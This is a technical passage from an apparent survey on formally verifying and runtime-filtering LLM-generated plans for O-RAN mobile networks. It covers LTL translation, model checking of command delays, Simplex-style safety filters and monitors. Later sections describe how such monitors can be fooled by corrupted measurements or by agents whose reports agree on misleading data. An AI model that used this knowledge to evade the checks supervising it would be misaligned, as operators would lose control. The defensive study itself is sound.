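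*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) adds a human expert to review the formulas. An LLM translates each requirement into LTL or first-order logic, which can express statements about all objects of a kind, and tries again until the expert approves the formula. Standard verification tools then check each plan, and the LLM uses an explanation of any violation to revise the plan. The system can reuse an approved formula for every later plan with the same requirement, so the expert's work does not grow with the number of plans.

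Xu and colleagues used 50 problems about stacking blocks and 50 about driving between cities. The full system solved more of them than a single attempt by the LLM did, but this measures planning, not translation. They do not report how many formulas the expert rejected. They also gave the LLM considerable help by including code for two of the four actions in the prompt for the block problems.

A reviewer has to check how a formula's letters are defined as well as the formula itself, because the definitions are not part of it. One of the approved formulas expresses the requirement to visit cities C and D before city G. It requires that at every moment the driver has not reached G until both C and D are true. This is correct because C means "the driver has already reached C", and likewise for D. If the letters meant "the driver is now in this city", C and D could never be true together, and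 the checker would reject every plan.

These results do not give an error rate for telecom requirements. Measuring one would require operators' requests paired with formulas written by experts. It would also require plans on which a correct formula and a nearly correct one give different verdicts, such as the plan with the 20-minute gap. On most ordinary plans, G(m → e) and G(m → F e) would give the same verdict, so a weak translation would appear accurate.

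### Proofs against the wrong formula

Critics can argue that formal checking only shifts the problem from the plan to the formula. A proof against a wrong formula does not show whether the plan meets the requirement, and it may do harm if an operator relies on it to approve a plan without reading it. The objection is stronger when one LLM writes both the plan and the formula, as in *As You Wish*.

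Formulas that are too strict are easier to notice than formulas that are too weak. If a formula is too strict, the checker rejects good plans, and the people who need the maintenance done will probably ask why. If it is too weak or vacuously true, plans pass and nobody has a reason to investigate. Safeguards therefore especially need to catch formulas that allow too much.

One safeguard is a library of properties that engineers write and review by hand. An entry might read "always, while [work] is under way, [service] is possible in [area]". The LLM only selects an entry and fills in the blanks, and ordinary code can check that the area exists and that its list of squares is not empty. For emergency calls, the operator can apply the property to every plan, whatever the request, so that a misread request cannot weaken it. Ramani and colleagues avoid such templates, which the earlier tool VeriPlan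 uses, and want to depend less on experts. In a mobile network, however, the same emergency-call property would apply to thousands of plans, so the expert work would be easy to justify.

A library contains only what its writers foresaw, so it might have no entry for a request such as "keep the street outside the hospital covered during Saturday's marathon". If an LLM translates that request into a formula, the system can turn the formula back into English for the operator to confirm. For the weak formula above, the English would be "whenever maintenance is under way, emergency calls are possible then or later", and a careful reader would notice "or later". Using an LLM to translate back into English is risky because it may write a plausible sentence based on variable names such as "maintenance" and "emergency_call_possible", which would hide the error. Fixed rules produce clumsier English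 but translate the formula as written. Translating back into English also cannot reveal the vacuous case, where the formula is right but the maintenance flag is wrong.

Example traces can reveal both problems. A trace is a short timeline of network states, and software can generate some that satisfy the formula and some that violate it. For G(m → F e), an engineer might see a timeline in which A is off from 1:00 to 3:00, the farms have no coverage and the result is "allowed". The engineer could then spot the mistake without knowing any logic. For the vacuous formula, the engineer could ask for a timeline of the plan in which maintenance takes place, and the software would find none. If the LLM produces two possible translations, the software can look for a timeline that satisfies only one of them, and the engineer can decide whether that timeline should be allowed.

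An engineer can look at only a few traces, and an error may appear only in a case that nobody generated. Traces are probably most useful for testing library entries, where one careful review benefits many plans. For a one-off request, an operator may have time to read only one English sentence and two or three timelines.

Ramani, Grigorev, Xu and their colleagues did not measure how many wrong formulas any of these safeguards would catch. Without such measurements, the cautious choice is to let LLM translations add properties to a hand-written library but never remove or relax one. A mistranslated request about the marathon could then leave the hospital's street without coverage for ordinary calls, but the plan would still have to satisfy the emergency-call property.

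## Formal checking of a plan before it is carried out

Once engineers have written a property, software can search a mathematical model of the network for an execution that violates it. If the search covers every execution the model allows and finds no violation, the property holds for that model. The simplest case is checking a single configuration that does not change over time. Plans are harder to check because their commands can take effect in different orders.

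### Static configurations

A constraint solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exist. To check that all permitted settings of a network have a certain property, engineers give the solver the rules that the settings must obey and the condition that the property is false. Any values the solver finds are settings that obey the rules but lack the property. If the solver proves that no such values exist, all permitted settings have the property.

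Suppose a cell has 100 resource blocks, a planner may reserve 10 to 35 of them for each of three slices, and at least 5 blocks must stay free for emergency calls. The solver finds that three reservations of 35 would total 105 blocks, more than the cell has. If the operator lowers the upper limit to 30, the reservations total at most 90 blocks, and the solver proves that all 9,261 combinations are acceptable. The planner can then choose any of them without a new check.

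Static verifiers have a longer history in fixed networks. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) cites VeriFlow, a 2013 system that verifies network-wide rules in real time, and Hoyan, which checks Alibaba's worldwide network. *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2025) notes that simulation takes a lot of computing power and lacks the formal guarantees that static verification gives.

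Some researchers use the word "formal" for much weaker checks. *Approach for the Network Configuration of Wireless Systems* (Fricke and Jasperneite, 2026) describes an LLM that writes commands for a commercial 5G system. The paper's "formal verification" step checks the format of each command, and other steps check the value ranges and whether the command covers the whole request. In the paper's sample output, the LLM's command goes to a different network address from the one in the reference answer. A format check would not catch this, because a wrong address can still be correctly formatted.

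A proof that the old and new configurations are both safe does not show that moving from one to the other is safe, because the network may pass through an unsafe state during the change.

### Model checking step by step

A model checker treats the network as a set of states joined by transitions. Take a plan with two commands, which hand a phone over from cell B to cell A and then put B to sleep. A state records which cell serves the phone and whether B is awake, so there are four possible states. The property is that B never sleeps while it serves the phone. If either command may take effect first, the checker works as follows:

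1. It starts in the state where B is awake and serves the phone, and confirms that the property holds.
2. It lists every command that could take effect next, which here means the handover and the sleep command.
3. It follows the handover, after which A serves the phone. Only the sleep command remains, and it leads to a final state with the phone on A and B asleep. The property holds in both states.
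4. It goes back to the start and follows the sleep command instead. B is now asleep but still serves the phone, so the property fails.
5. It stops and reports the path to the bad state.

The reported path is called a counterexample. An engineer can compare it with what the real network does, and software can use it to repair the plan. If the checker had tried every transition without reaching a bad state, it would have proved the property.

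Counterexamples often involve events that are rare in tests. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, asked GPT-4o-mini to write programs that turn a robot right at an intersection. One program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on. Model checking showed that another pedestrian could arrive after the stop and go undetected, because the program did not check for pedestrians again before moving. The researchers also trained the LLM on 100 programs that had passed the check, after which it wrote compliant driving programs nearly every time. This training makes a planner more useful, but each new program still needs a check.

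The main practical difficulty is the number of states, which grows so fast that the problem is called state explosion. If each of 20 commands may or may not have taken effect, there are up to 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. With 40 commands, there are up to about a trillion. Every phone, cell or possible delay in the model multiplies the number. To keep the search manageable, engineers leave details out of the model, limit how many steps they check, or skip command sequences whose order cannot affect the result.

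### Adding probabilities

Ordinary model checking rejects a plan if a single execution is bad, however unlikely that execution is. This is too strict for some network properties. An operator cannot guarantee that a cell will always have room for another phone, for example, but may be able to guarantee this with high probability. Probabilistic model checking adds a probability or a rate to each transition and calculates how likely a property is to hold.

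In *Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification*, Metere, Ye and colleagues (2024) applied PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, to a rule for switching cells off. Their model has three cells and nine phones in fixed places. Each cell can serve up to five phones and goes on standby when it serves none. A phone stays on for 100 time units on average and off for 10. When it switches on, it connects to an active cell with free capacity or, if there is none, wakes a cell on standby. If neither is possible, it has no service.

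A transition with rate λ happens within t time units with probability

1 − e^(−λt).

A phone that is off switches on at a rate of 0.1 per time unit, so the probability that it switches on within 10 units is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. From these rates, PRISM calculates the probability that a given phone connects within t units, starting from each state in which it is on but has no connection, and takes the lowest value.

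This probability reached 0.97 after 4 time units for seven of the phones, but was still just under 0.5 after 20 time units for the other two. Only the third cell reaches these two phones, and it covers six phones but has room for five. Raising every cell's capacity to six solved the problem for the phone the researchers examined in detail. The change also left the first cell almost permanently on standby, which saved energy.

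Checking that "the phone eventually connects" would miss this problem, because the two badly served phones will almost certainly connect once other phones switch off.

The answers depend on the rates, which Metere and colleagues assume an AI-based xApp can learn. Their model leaves out movement and assumes that every covered phone has a strong enough signal. They report that state explosion can occur as the numbers of phones and cells grow, and suggest sampling executions instead of searching them exhaustively. They consider the models too small to control a real network. The study checks a switching rule and involves no LLM, but LLM plans often contain similar rules, such as "wake B if A's load stays above 60%".

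In this model, a cell wakes and a phone connects to it in a single step. Real commands travel over different interfaces and take time, so an unsafe state can arise while they are in transit.

### Six events in the life of a command

*VeraRAN* models this interval by splitting each command into as many as six events. For a command that puts cell B to sleep, they are roughly as follows:

| Event | What happens |
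|---|---|
| Request | Control software issues the command |
| Delivery | The command reaches the software that runs B |
| Acceptance | That software replies that it has accepted the command |
| Application | B goes to sleep |
| Completion | The software that runs B reports that it has finished |
| Observation | A separate measurement shows that B is asleep |

Request, delivery and application always happen in that order, and only application changes the network's state. For each type of command, engineers register an event contract, which lists the events, their possible orders and their delays. The verifier allows for any order of the other three events unless the contract specifies one.

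Time in the model passes in ticks, which do not correspond to a fixed number of milliseconds. Delivering a command takes 0 to 1 tick over E2 and 1 to 3 ticks over O1. Applying it takes another 1 to 2 ticks for most actions and 1 to 3 for preparing a handover. Suppose the planner sends a handover command over E2 and a sleep command over O1, both at tick 0, and applying the handover takes 1 to 3 ticks. The handover then takes effect between ticks 1 and 4, and the sleep command between ticks 2 and 5.

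The sleep command is slower on average, so the plan may look safe. But the following execution lies within the bounds:

- Tick 0: the software requests both commands.
- Tick 1: both commands arrive.
- Tick 2: B goes to sleep while it still serves the phone.
- Tick 4: the handover takes effect, two ticks too late.

Each command has six possible combinations of delays, so there are 36 in all. In 23 of them the handover takes effect first, and in 5 the sleep command does. In the remaining 8, both take effect in the same tick, and the verifier checks both orders. The plan can therefore go wrong in 13 of the 36.

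### Why acceptance is not enough

The software can avoid the problem by requesting the sleep command three ticks after the handover. B then goes to sleep at tick 5 at the earliest, and the handover has taken effect by tick 4. This works only while the delays stay within the assumed bounds. Acceptance shows only that the base-station software has taken on the command, so waiting for it may not be more reliable, even though it uses a message from the network.

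The researchers compared several rules for releasing a dependent command in ns-O-RAN, a network simulator. They tested a handover followed by sleep, and a move of resource blocks from one slice to another. In the second case, suppose the two slices have 20 and 30 blocks and their total must not fall below 50. Taking 5 blocks from one slice before adding them to the other drops the total to 45, which is below the limit. Adding them first raises the total to 55 before it returns to 50, but this requires 5 free blocks, so the verifier also has to check the cell's capacity.

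| When the software releases the dependent command | Handover then sleep: safe runs out of 30 | Moving blocks: safe runs out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0 | 0 |
| After 60 milliseconds | 23 | 17 |
| After acceptance | 30 | 0 |
| After completion | 30 | 30 |
| After application | 30 | 30 |

Waiting for acceptance protected every handover, but only because a fixed delay in the path of the sleep command made B go to sleep 6.786 milliseconds after the handover took effect. An operator who tested only handovers could wrongly conclude that acceptance was a safe signal. Waiting for completion worked in both cases because these contracts place completion after application, but other equipment may not do so.

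The researchers also measured the time between a command's acceptance and its application on running base-station software. The median was 0.455 milliseconds in normal operation and 50.897 milliseconds when they added a 50-millisecond delay before application. These measurements confirm that acceptance and application are distinct events. They cover only 30 commands of one type over E2, so they do not show how long the gap is for sleep commands over O1 or on other vendors' equipment.

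### Repairing the plan and checking it again

When the verifier finds a counterexample, a companion program called VeraSync adds a barrier, which makes one command wait for an event in another. In the handover example, the barrier is

application of the handover ≺ request to sleep,

where ≺ means "comes before". With the barrier, B goes to sleep between tick 3 and tick 9 and never before the handover has taken effect. If the handover takes longer than the bounds allow, the sleep command waits. If proof of the handover never arrives, B stays awake and the operator loses some energy savings. The software that enforces the barriers while the plan runs therefore has to recognise valid proof, including which command and version it refers to.

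Some base stations have a built-in way to receive a command early and hold it until another event occurs. For these stations, a weaker barrier is enough, which delays applying the sleep command but not requesting it. This lets plans finish sooner.

Adding a barrier can create a new problem, so the verifier checks the whole plan again. Imagine that cell B may sleep only after its phones have moved to A, that the phones may move only after A has raised its power, and that A may raise its power only after B has gone to sleep. Each rule is sensible, but together they make every command wait forever. The network stays in a safe state and the plan achieves nothing. The verifier therefore certifies a plan only if

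- every state in every execution satisfies the safety properties, and
- every execution finishes within a set number of ticks.

VeraSync builds its barriers from a library of templates and makes up to four rounds of repairs. If no template fits, or the plan cannot finish, VeraSync withholds the plan. It does not invent new commands or ask the LLM for another attempt.

A simpler repair is to make each command wait until the previous one has taken effect, but this can make plans much slower. In a test of 144 plans, only 72 were certified within a 64-tick limit when run this way, though all 144 were certified when the limit was raised to 128. With VeraSync's barriers, all 144 plans met the 64-tick limit, and half had a worst-case finishing time of 17 ticks or less. On average, the barriers left about 87% of command pairs free to take effect in either order.

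### Skipping orders that make no difference

A plan can run faster if its commands can take effect in any order, but the verifier then has more orders to check. Many of these orders lead to the same result. If one command puts a cell in Hamburg to sleep and another changes a slice in Munich, the network reaches the same state whichever takes effect first, so the verifier needs to explore only one of the two orders. Skipping such redundant orders is called partial-order reduction.

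The verifier uses a registered list of everything that each command reads or changes, such as a cell's power state or a slice's blocks. Two commands conflict if one changes something that the other reads or changes. The verifier divides the plan's commands into groups with no conflicts between them, checks each group separately and combines the results. For two groups with 1,000 states each, it searches about 2,000 states in total, while a joint search might cover a million.

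On plans with 20, 30 and 40 commands, the method explored 94.6% to 95.0% fewer states. For 40-command plans, it explored 1,780 states instead of 35,481 and checked 95% of the plans within 327 milliseconds, whereas an LLM may take seconds to write a plan.

These test plans were easy to divide into separate groups. The researchers also tried plans of 60 to 100 commands that the verifier could not divide. For these, another pruning method, which skips redundant orderings within a group, cut the number of states by only 13.2%. The 100-command plans still took a median of 27.9 seconds to verify, which would be acceptable for a change planned hours ahead but too slow for responding to a sudden overload. A dense city network, where neighbouring cells share phones and interfere with each other, might produce many plans that cannot be divided.

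Pruning can also cause errors. If raising one cell's power disturbs a neighbouring cell but the list omits this effect, the verifier may treat two conflicting commands as independent and skip checking the dangerous order. The system falls back to a full search when it detects missing entries, but it cannot detect an effect that nobody has described. The pruned and full searches gave the same verdicts in 1,250 test cases. This is good evidence that the pruning software works, but it does not show that the lists are complete for real equipment.

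### How often LLM plans failed

Two open models from the Qwen family, one with 35 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, wrote plans for the same 192 tasks. The tasks covered energy saving, mobility and load, and network slices, with equal numbers of urgent and relaxed deadlines. Of the larger model's 177 plans that passed the ordinary checks, 51 were unsafe (28.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.6% to 35.9%). About 80% of the smaller model's plans that passed were unsafe. Both models are fairly small, so stronger LLMs may make fewer of these mistakes.

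All 51 unsafe plans from the larger model began and ended in safe states and would have been safe if every command had taken effect instantly. In 25 of them, events such as a handover and a sleep command could happen in the wrong order. In the other 26, commands on different interfaces changed resources at different times.

Urgency accounted for almost all the failures. Of the larger model's plans, 50 of the 81 urgent ones were unsafe, compared with 1 of the 96 relaxed ones. Energy and slice plans had a deadline of 8 ticks when urgent and 20 when relaxed. The short deadlines probably led the LLM to send commands close together. The overall unsafe rate of 28.8% depends on the mix of tasks. If only one plan in ten were urgent, the same rates would give about 7%. However, urgent plans are needed for events such as a sudden loss of coverage, which can affect emergency calls.

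### What the certificate covers

VeraSync repaired all 144 plans in the confirmation test. The researchers chose these from plans that had an unsafe execution and belonged to families within the repair method's declared scope, so they were not a random sample of LLM output. The researchers fixed the selection rule in advance and did not use repair results to choose plans, which makes the test fair within that scope. In a separate test, the system repaired all 100 cases that its templates could express and correctly declined the other 290. The paper gives no repair rate for the LLM's 51 unsafe plans, so the share of everyday plans that an operator could repair is unknown.

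The certificate covers eight registered types of command and assumes that their contracts and delay bounds hold. Exceeding a delay bound is less serious if a barrier controls the order of two commands, because the delay holds up the plan but does not reverse the order. A plan that relies on a fixed wait has no such protection. Even if the verifier certifies the plan with a three-tick wait described above, a slow handover could still leave a phone on a sleeping cell.

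The verifier also stops at the end of the plan or at its time limit. This is enough for a short list of commands, but not for a rule that keeps switching cells on and off until morning. A probabilistic model like the one by Metere and colleagues is probably better suited to such rules.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* states that a proof about a model carries over to the real system only if the model captures complete information about that system. A model of a real mobile network would hardly ever meet this condition literally. In practice, the model needs to include everything that could affect the chosen property. For the handover example, that means at least the phones, the cells and every delay between them.

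### When verified plans run together

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem that appears to let an operator check several small plans separately and run them all in one night, without checking the sequence as a whole. If each program satisfies a safety property, a sequence of those programs in any order also satisfies it, provided that the joins between them meet a certain condition. This seems to conflict with *VeraRAN*, where commands that were each valid formed unsafe plans.

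The two results are consistent because the theorem assumes that each command takes effect before the next one starts. In Yang and colleagues' model, programs run one after another, and a function returns a flag once the system has executed it. In a radio network, the reply to a command may mean only that the command was accepted, so the next command can take effect before it. The 51 unsafe plans were all safe when each command took effect instantly, as commands do in the theorem. A barrier that waits until a command has been applied restores this assumption for the commands that need it.

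The condition on joins requires that the last state of one program and the first state of the next never break the property, whatever permitted events came before. Yang and colleagues, for example, require that a robot not move in the step after it sees a pedestrian. If one program ends just as a pedestrian appears and the next begins by driving forward, the sequence breaks this rule even though each program obeys it when run alone. Someone still has to check the joins, but this takes much less work than checking every possible sequence.

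Even with safe joins, the theorem is too broad as stated. The property "after cell N goes to sleep, cell A never goes to sleep" provides a counterexample. Suppose one plan puts N to sleep, and a second takes a measurement and then puts A to sleep. Each plan satisfies the property alone, because neither puts both cells to sleep. The join is also safe, because taking a measurement after N goes to sleep breaks no rule. But running the first plan and then the second puts A to sleep after N, which violates the property.

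The proof fails in this case because it relies on the assumption that a program that is safe on its own remains safe after any earlier program. This assumption holds for properties about a single state or two neighbouring states, which include all the properties in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but it can fail for properties that depend on events further back.

Engineers can often avoid the problem by describing the current state instead of past events. The property becomes "N and A are never both asleep", and the checker tests each plan from every possible starting state. The plan that puts A to sleep would then fail unless it first made sure N was awake. Alternatively, the operator can check each plan against the network's actual state and repeat the check if that state changes. VeraRAN's certificates work this way. Each one applies to a particular starting state and particular versions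 of the resources the plan uses, so the verifier has to recheck the plan if another plan has since changed them.

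## Enforcing safety limits while the network runs

A certificate for a plan applies only to the starting state and delays that the verifier assumed, and some plans install rules that keep switching cells for hours. Runtime assurance checks each action just before the network carries it out and substitutes a trusted action if the check fails. It requires no proof about the LLM because it checks the commands themselves.

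### The Simplex architecture

Much of runtime assurance descends from the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s to upgrade control software while the equipment it controlled kept running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gave an early account of how a system could survive errors in a newly installed module. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the idea to a process that semiconductor factories use to deposit thin films. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

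A Simplex system has an untrusted controller, a trusted fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which of them acts. In an aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses as an example, the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the monitor's rule in a form equivalent to this:

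- u = u_des, if φ(x, u_des) ∈ C;
- u = u_b, otherwise.

Here x is the current state, u_des is the action the untrusted controller proposes, φ(x, u_des) is the predicted next state, C is a set of safe states, and u_b is the fallback's action.

The set C must contain only states that leave the fallback enough time to prevent harm. Suppose cell B is asleep and takes 30 seconds to wake, while the load on cell A can rise by at most one resource block per second. A can serve new phones as long as it has any free block, but the monitor must wake B when A still has 30 free blocks. If it waits until A has 10, A may be full for 20 seconds before B can help. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify in advance that the fallback keeps the system inside such a set. The paper also extends Simplex to systems with many components, each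 with a contract that states what it guarantees and what it needs from the others.

If the boundary of C is too cautious, the fallback takes over unnecessarily and performance suffers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares several ways to decide when to switch. Engineers can work out formulas in advance, which are quick to evaluate but may be restrictive. The system can also prove safety afresh while it runs, which takes more computing time. A fixed approximation of the safe region is a compromise, but it remains cautious for highly nonlinear systems.

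If the prediction is right and the fallback works from every state in C, the system stays safe whatever the untrusted controller proposes, even if the proposals are random. The quality of an LLM's proposals affects only how often the fallback has to act and how well the network performs.

### An LLM as a slow supervisor

An LLM that takes seconds to answer cannot propose an action every 100 milliseconds. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of LLMs in control systems, recommend that the LLM set goals and limits for a fast controller whose stability engineers have already established. In slightly simplified notation, the fast controller computes

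u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(t_k)) for t_k ≤ t < t_{k+1},

where x(t) is the current state and θ(t_k) contains the settings that the LLM chose at time t_k. These settings stay in force until the next answer. In the energy-saving plan, θ might include the load on A at which B wakes, such as 60% of its blocks. The function κ is then ordinary code that compares the load with the threshold, perhaps thousands of times between two answers.

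Du and Chan point out that control engineers already have methods for most of the problems this causes. They can treat a slow answer as a delay and a failed request as a lost data packet, after which the old settings remain. They can treat a wrong answer as a disturbance δ added to the ideal settings θ*:

θ = θ* + δ.

If the fast controller tolerates bounded disturbances and δ is bounded with high probability, the effect on the network is bounded too. Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem, because each system would have to meet these conditions. Nobody currently has a general bound on an LLM's errors, and Du and Chan found almost no formal stability analysis in the work on LLMs for networks. The template suits numerical settings, such as a wake threshold, better than discrete choices, such as which cell to put to sleep, because only a numerical setting can be slightly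 wrong.

A safety filter between the LLM and the network removes the need to bound the LLM's error, because it limits which settings reach the network however large the error is. Du and Chan find that guarantees are strongest where the LLM works offline and engineers verify its output before using it, and weakest where the LLM issues the actions itself. If the LLM instead supervises a fast controller and a filter limits its settings, the system keeps the controller's guarantees and can still adapt to new requests.

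### Limits and targets in xTRUCE

*xTRUCE* puts a filter of this kind in the near-real-time RIC, where the O-RAN specifications reserve a place for resolving conflicts between xApps. The xApps, some of which may use LLMs, submit structured proposals instead of commanding the base stations directly. Each proposal lists the KPIs the xApp is responsible for, a target for each, and whether the target is hard or soft. A gateway discards proposals that are malformed, out of date or outside the xApp's authority. The system treats the remaining proposals as untrusted because they can still be impossible, contradictory or invented.

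The software runs in epochs, which last one second in the simulations and a tenth of a second in the radio test. In each epoch, it reads the network's state s_t over E2 and computes one action a_t for all the cells. It sets power and shares of resource blocks every epoch, but changes which cells are on and which cell serves each phone only every few epochs. An accepted proposal stays valid for a set period, so the software never waits for an LLM to answer.

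The action has to respect two layers of fixed constraints, and a third layer contains the targets:

- Physical limits include each cell's maximum power and the rule that the shares of a resource block cannot add up to more than the whole block.
- Operator rules include a minimum data rate, called a rate floor, for each protected user. They also limit how much power, block shares, active cells and phone assignments may change at once.
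- Targets come from the xApps. The software may relax them when they conflict.

Let C_phys be the set of actions within the physical limits, and C_oper the set that obeys the operator rules. The safe action set is

H_t = C_phys(s_t) ∩ C_oper(s_t, a_{t−1}),

where a_{t−1} is the previous action, which matters because of the limits on change. No proposal appears in this formula. The proposals only influence which action in H_t the software chooses.

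### Relaxing targets by priority

The operator assigns each hard target a priority, which no xApp can change. For each priority class ℓ, the software adds up the weighted squares of the shortfalls:

V_ℓ = Σ β_j ξ_j²,

where ξ_j is the amount by which target j is missed and β_j is its weight. It first makes V_1 as small as possible using only actions in H_t. It then minimizes V_2 without making V_1 worse, apart from a small tolerance, and continues down the list. If several actions are equally good, it picks one that comes close to the soft targets and differs little from the previous action.

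In an invented example, a cell has 100 resource blocks that each deliver 0.2 megabits per second (Mbps), for a total of 20 Mbps. It serves an ambulance's video link and visitors to a stadium. The operator guarantees 4 Mbps for the video link but has made no guarantee to the visitors. One xApp requests 12 Mbps for the ambulance with priority 1, and another requests 14 Mbps for the visitors with priority 2. The requests total 26 Mbps, so the cell cannot meet both. The priority rule gives the ambulance 12 Mbps and the visitors 8 Mbps, leaving the visitors 6 Mbps short, so V_1 = 0 and V_2 = 6² = 36. With equal priorities and weights, each would fall 3 Mbps short.

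The next table shows what happens if an xApp's request is badly wrong. For comparison, the last column shows both requests scaled down in proportion until they fit. Figures are in megabits per second, with the ambulance's first and the visitors' second. The example ignores the limits on change between epochs.

| Requests | Priority rule with a floor of 4 | Proportional scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 14 | 12 and 8 | 9.2 and 10.8 |
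| 12 and 200 | 12 and 8 | 1.1 and 18.9 |
| 0.4 and 200 | 4 and 16 | 0.04 and 19.96 |
| 120 and 14 | 20 and 0 | 17.9 and 2.1 |

With the priority rule, the ambulance never gets less than 4, even when its own xApp requests only 0.4. But in the last row, an absurd request for the ambulance leaves the visitors with no capacity. This breaks no rule, because the operator has set no floor for them. A call for help from somebody in the stadium is protected only if emergency calls have their own floor.

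### A checked action in every epoch

The optimization may not finish within an epoch, so the software chooses the first available action from this list:

1. The optimized action, if the software has computed and checked it before the deadline.
2. In an epoch when cells may switch on or off, the best checked action found so far among the possible configurations.
3. The previous action, if a new check shows that it is still in H_t.
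4. A baseline action, which keeps the same cells and phone assignments and uses the least total power that satisfies the fixed constraints.

To prove that every executed action belongs to H_t, the researchers note that the software has checked the action in the first three cases, and they assume that the baseline is always in H_t.

The proof depends heavily on that assumption. If the ambulance drives into a tunnel, there may be no action that gives it 4 megabits per second. H_t is then empty, and the proof does not cover what the network should do. An operator would need to decide in advance which rule to relax first, for example by lowering the ambulance's minimum before the minimum for emergency calls.

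### Results in simulation and over the air

The simulated network had four cells and 20 users, three of whom had a rate floor of 2 megabits per second. The researchers varied a "hallucination level" from 0 to 1, which set how often proposals were corrupted and how far they strayed from valid targets. They ran 600 epochs at each level with three methods.

| Method | Epochs that broke a physical limit | Epochs that broke a rate floor |
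|---|---|---|
| Carry out the most demanding requests directly | 85–99% | 30–86% |
| Clip and scale the requests to the physical limits | 0% | 65–92% |
| xTRUCE | 0% | 0% |

Clipping probably violated more rate floors than carrying out the requests directly because it scales down everyone's share, including that of protected users. The second row of the ambulance example shows the same effect. This result is a reason to be wary of checks like the one in *EvoRIC*, which test only whether an action is physically possible. It is weaker evidence that a network needs the full optimization, because the clipping method did not account for the floors. A method simpler than the full optimization, such as reserving the floors first and then clipping the rest, might have done much better.

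Scripts rather than LLMs produced the proposals in this test. This matters little for the proof, which allows any proposal. Priorities made only a modest difference to protected users, whose target was 3 megabits per second. When the researchers overloaded the network with requests for other users, the protected users' shortfall stayed near zero with priorities and rose to about 0.1 megabits per second without them.

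A separate test used live LLMs to examine whether an xApp can learn from a refusal. After each epoch's optimization, the software returns a "conflict certificate" that lists the missed targets, the size of each shortfall and the limits that caused it. ChatGPT-5.6 Terra started with an impossible data-rate target, and Claude Sonnet 5 with an impossible energy cap. With certificates, ChatGPT missed its target in 24% of rounds and Claude in 29%. When the software reported only whether the target had been met, the rates were 79% and 82%. Better feedback makes the LLM more useful, but H_t still ensures the safety of each action.

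The radio test used one indoor 5G cell with four devices, one of which had a minimum data rate of 0.5 megabits per second. Every action that xTRUCE sent satisfied the constraints at all three hallucination levels tested. With clipping, up to 9.4% of the physically valid actions violated the minimum rate. The optimization took a median of 13.3 milliseconds, but 58 of 540 calls (10.7%) missed the 100-millisecond deadline. Another 33 finished in time but without a verified optimum. In all 91 cases, the software used another checked action from the list.

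The share of late results may grow in larger networks. In simulations with a one-second deadline, the optimized action was ready in every epoch with one cell and five users, but in only 71% of epochs with six cells and 30 users. In the other epochs, the network stayed within its fixed limits but did less to meet the xApps' targets. A city has far more than 30 users, so an operator would probably have to divide the network into regions or use a faster solver.

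### Conditions that the tests left out

The researchers excluded simulated cases in which the protected users' rate floors could not be met, so the simulations never tested an empty H_t, the case in which the guarantee fails. Seeing no violations in a few hundred epochs also does not show that the true violation rate is zero.

Meeting a rate floor depends on interference as well as on the chosen action. The software measures interference in one epoch and treats it as constant in the next. In the simulations, the software added a margin for the largest increase in interference that the limits on power changes allow. The margin covers neighbouring cells under the same control, but someone else's transmitter could cause a larger increase.

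The radio test covered only the division of resource blocks, because the equipment could not control power and there was no second cell to hand phones over to. Scripted xApps again made the proposals. The researchers also measured the data rate of one block only once, in advance. If a device had moved to a place with a weaker signal, the same number of blocks would have delivered a lower data rate than the software calculated.

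The proof also assumes that an action takes effect in the epoch for which the software checked it. *VeraRAN* models command delays that could break this assumption, especially for cells that switch on and off.

### What a monitor has to observe

The safe action set depends on the measured state s_t. If the measurements are wrong, the software may compute the wrong set and approve an unsafe action, even though the proposals have no influence on the check. Some measurements come from phones, which the operator does not control. Engineers can estimate how often random errors occur and allow for them, but they cannot estimate a rate for deliberate errors.

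Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, proves when a monitor can keep its guarantee even if an attacker has corrupted a limited number of measurements. In a model without measurement noise, the measurements must contain enough independent information to determine the safety-relevant quantity despite the corruption. Otherwise, a safe network and an unsafe one can produce identical readings, and any monitor that relies on those readings must either miss some dangers or sometimes interrupt a safe network.

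The monitor only has to determine which side of the safety boundary the network is on. In Al-Eryani's model of six cells in a ring, a monitor could tolerate one corrupted measurement channel if it had to reconstruct the full state, but three if the safety property concerned only the total load. An operator can therefore make monitoring easier by stating the safety property in terms of the service that matters.

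Counters inside the base station help even more, provided that phones cannot falsify them. With three such counters, the monitor in the six-cell model could determine the state from trusted measurements alone, even if every channel that depended on phones was wrong at once. These numbers apply to one small, linearized model, and other networks may need more counters or counters in different places. Any operator should work out which measurements it can trust, and whether they suffice, before relying on a runtime monitor.

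A monitor that reads only messages from the agents it supervises has no trusted measurement of its own. Al-Eryani tested one that scores each agent by how well its reports match what the other agents expect. The monitor caught an agent that was wrong, but when all the agents reasoned correctly from misleading data, their reports agreed and the network still became unsafe. LLM agents that check one another's reports would have the same weakness unless at least one of them read trustworthy counters.

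When the measurements leave several states possible, a cautious monitor can switch to the fallback if any of them is dangerous. This never misses an unsafe state that is consistent with the data, but it causes unnecessary switches. In an energy-saving plan, these may do little harm, since the fallback would keep a few extra cells switched on. They would do more harm if the fallback withdrew capacity from a crowded area.

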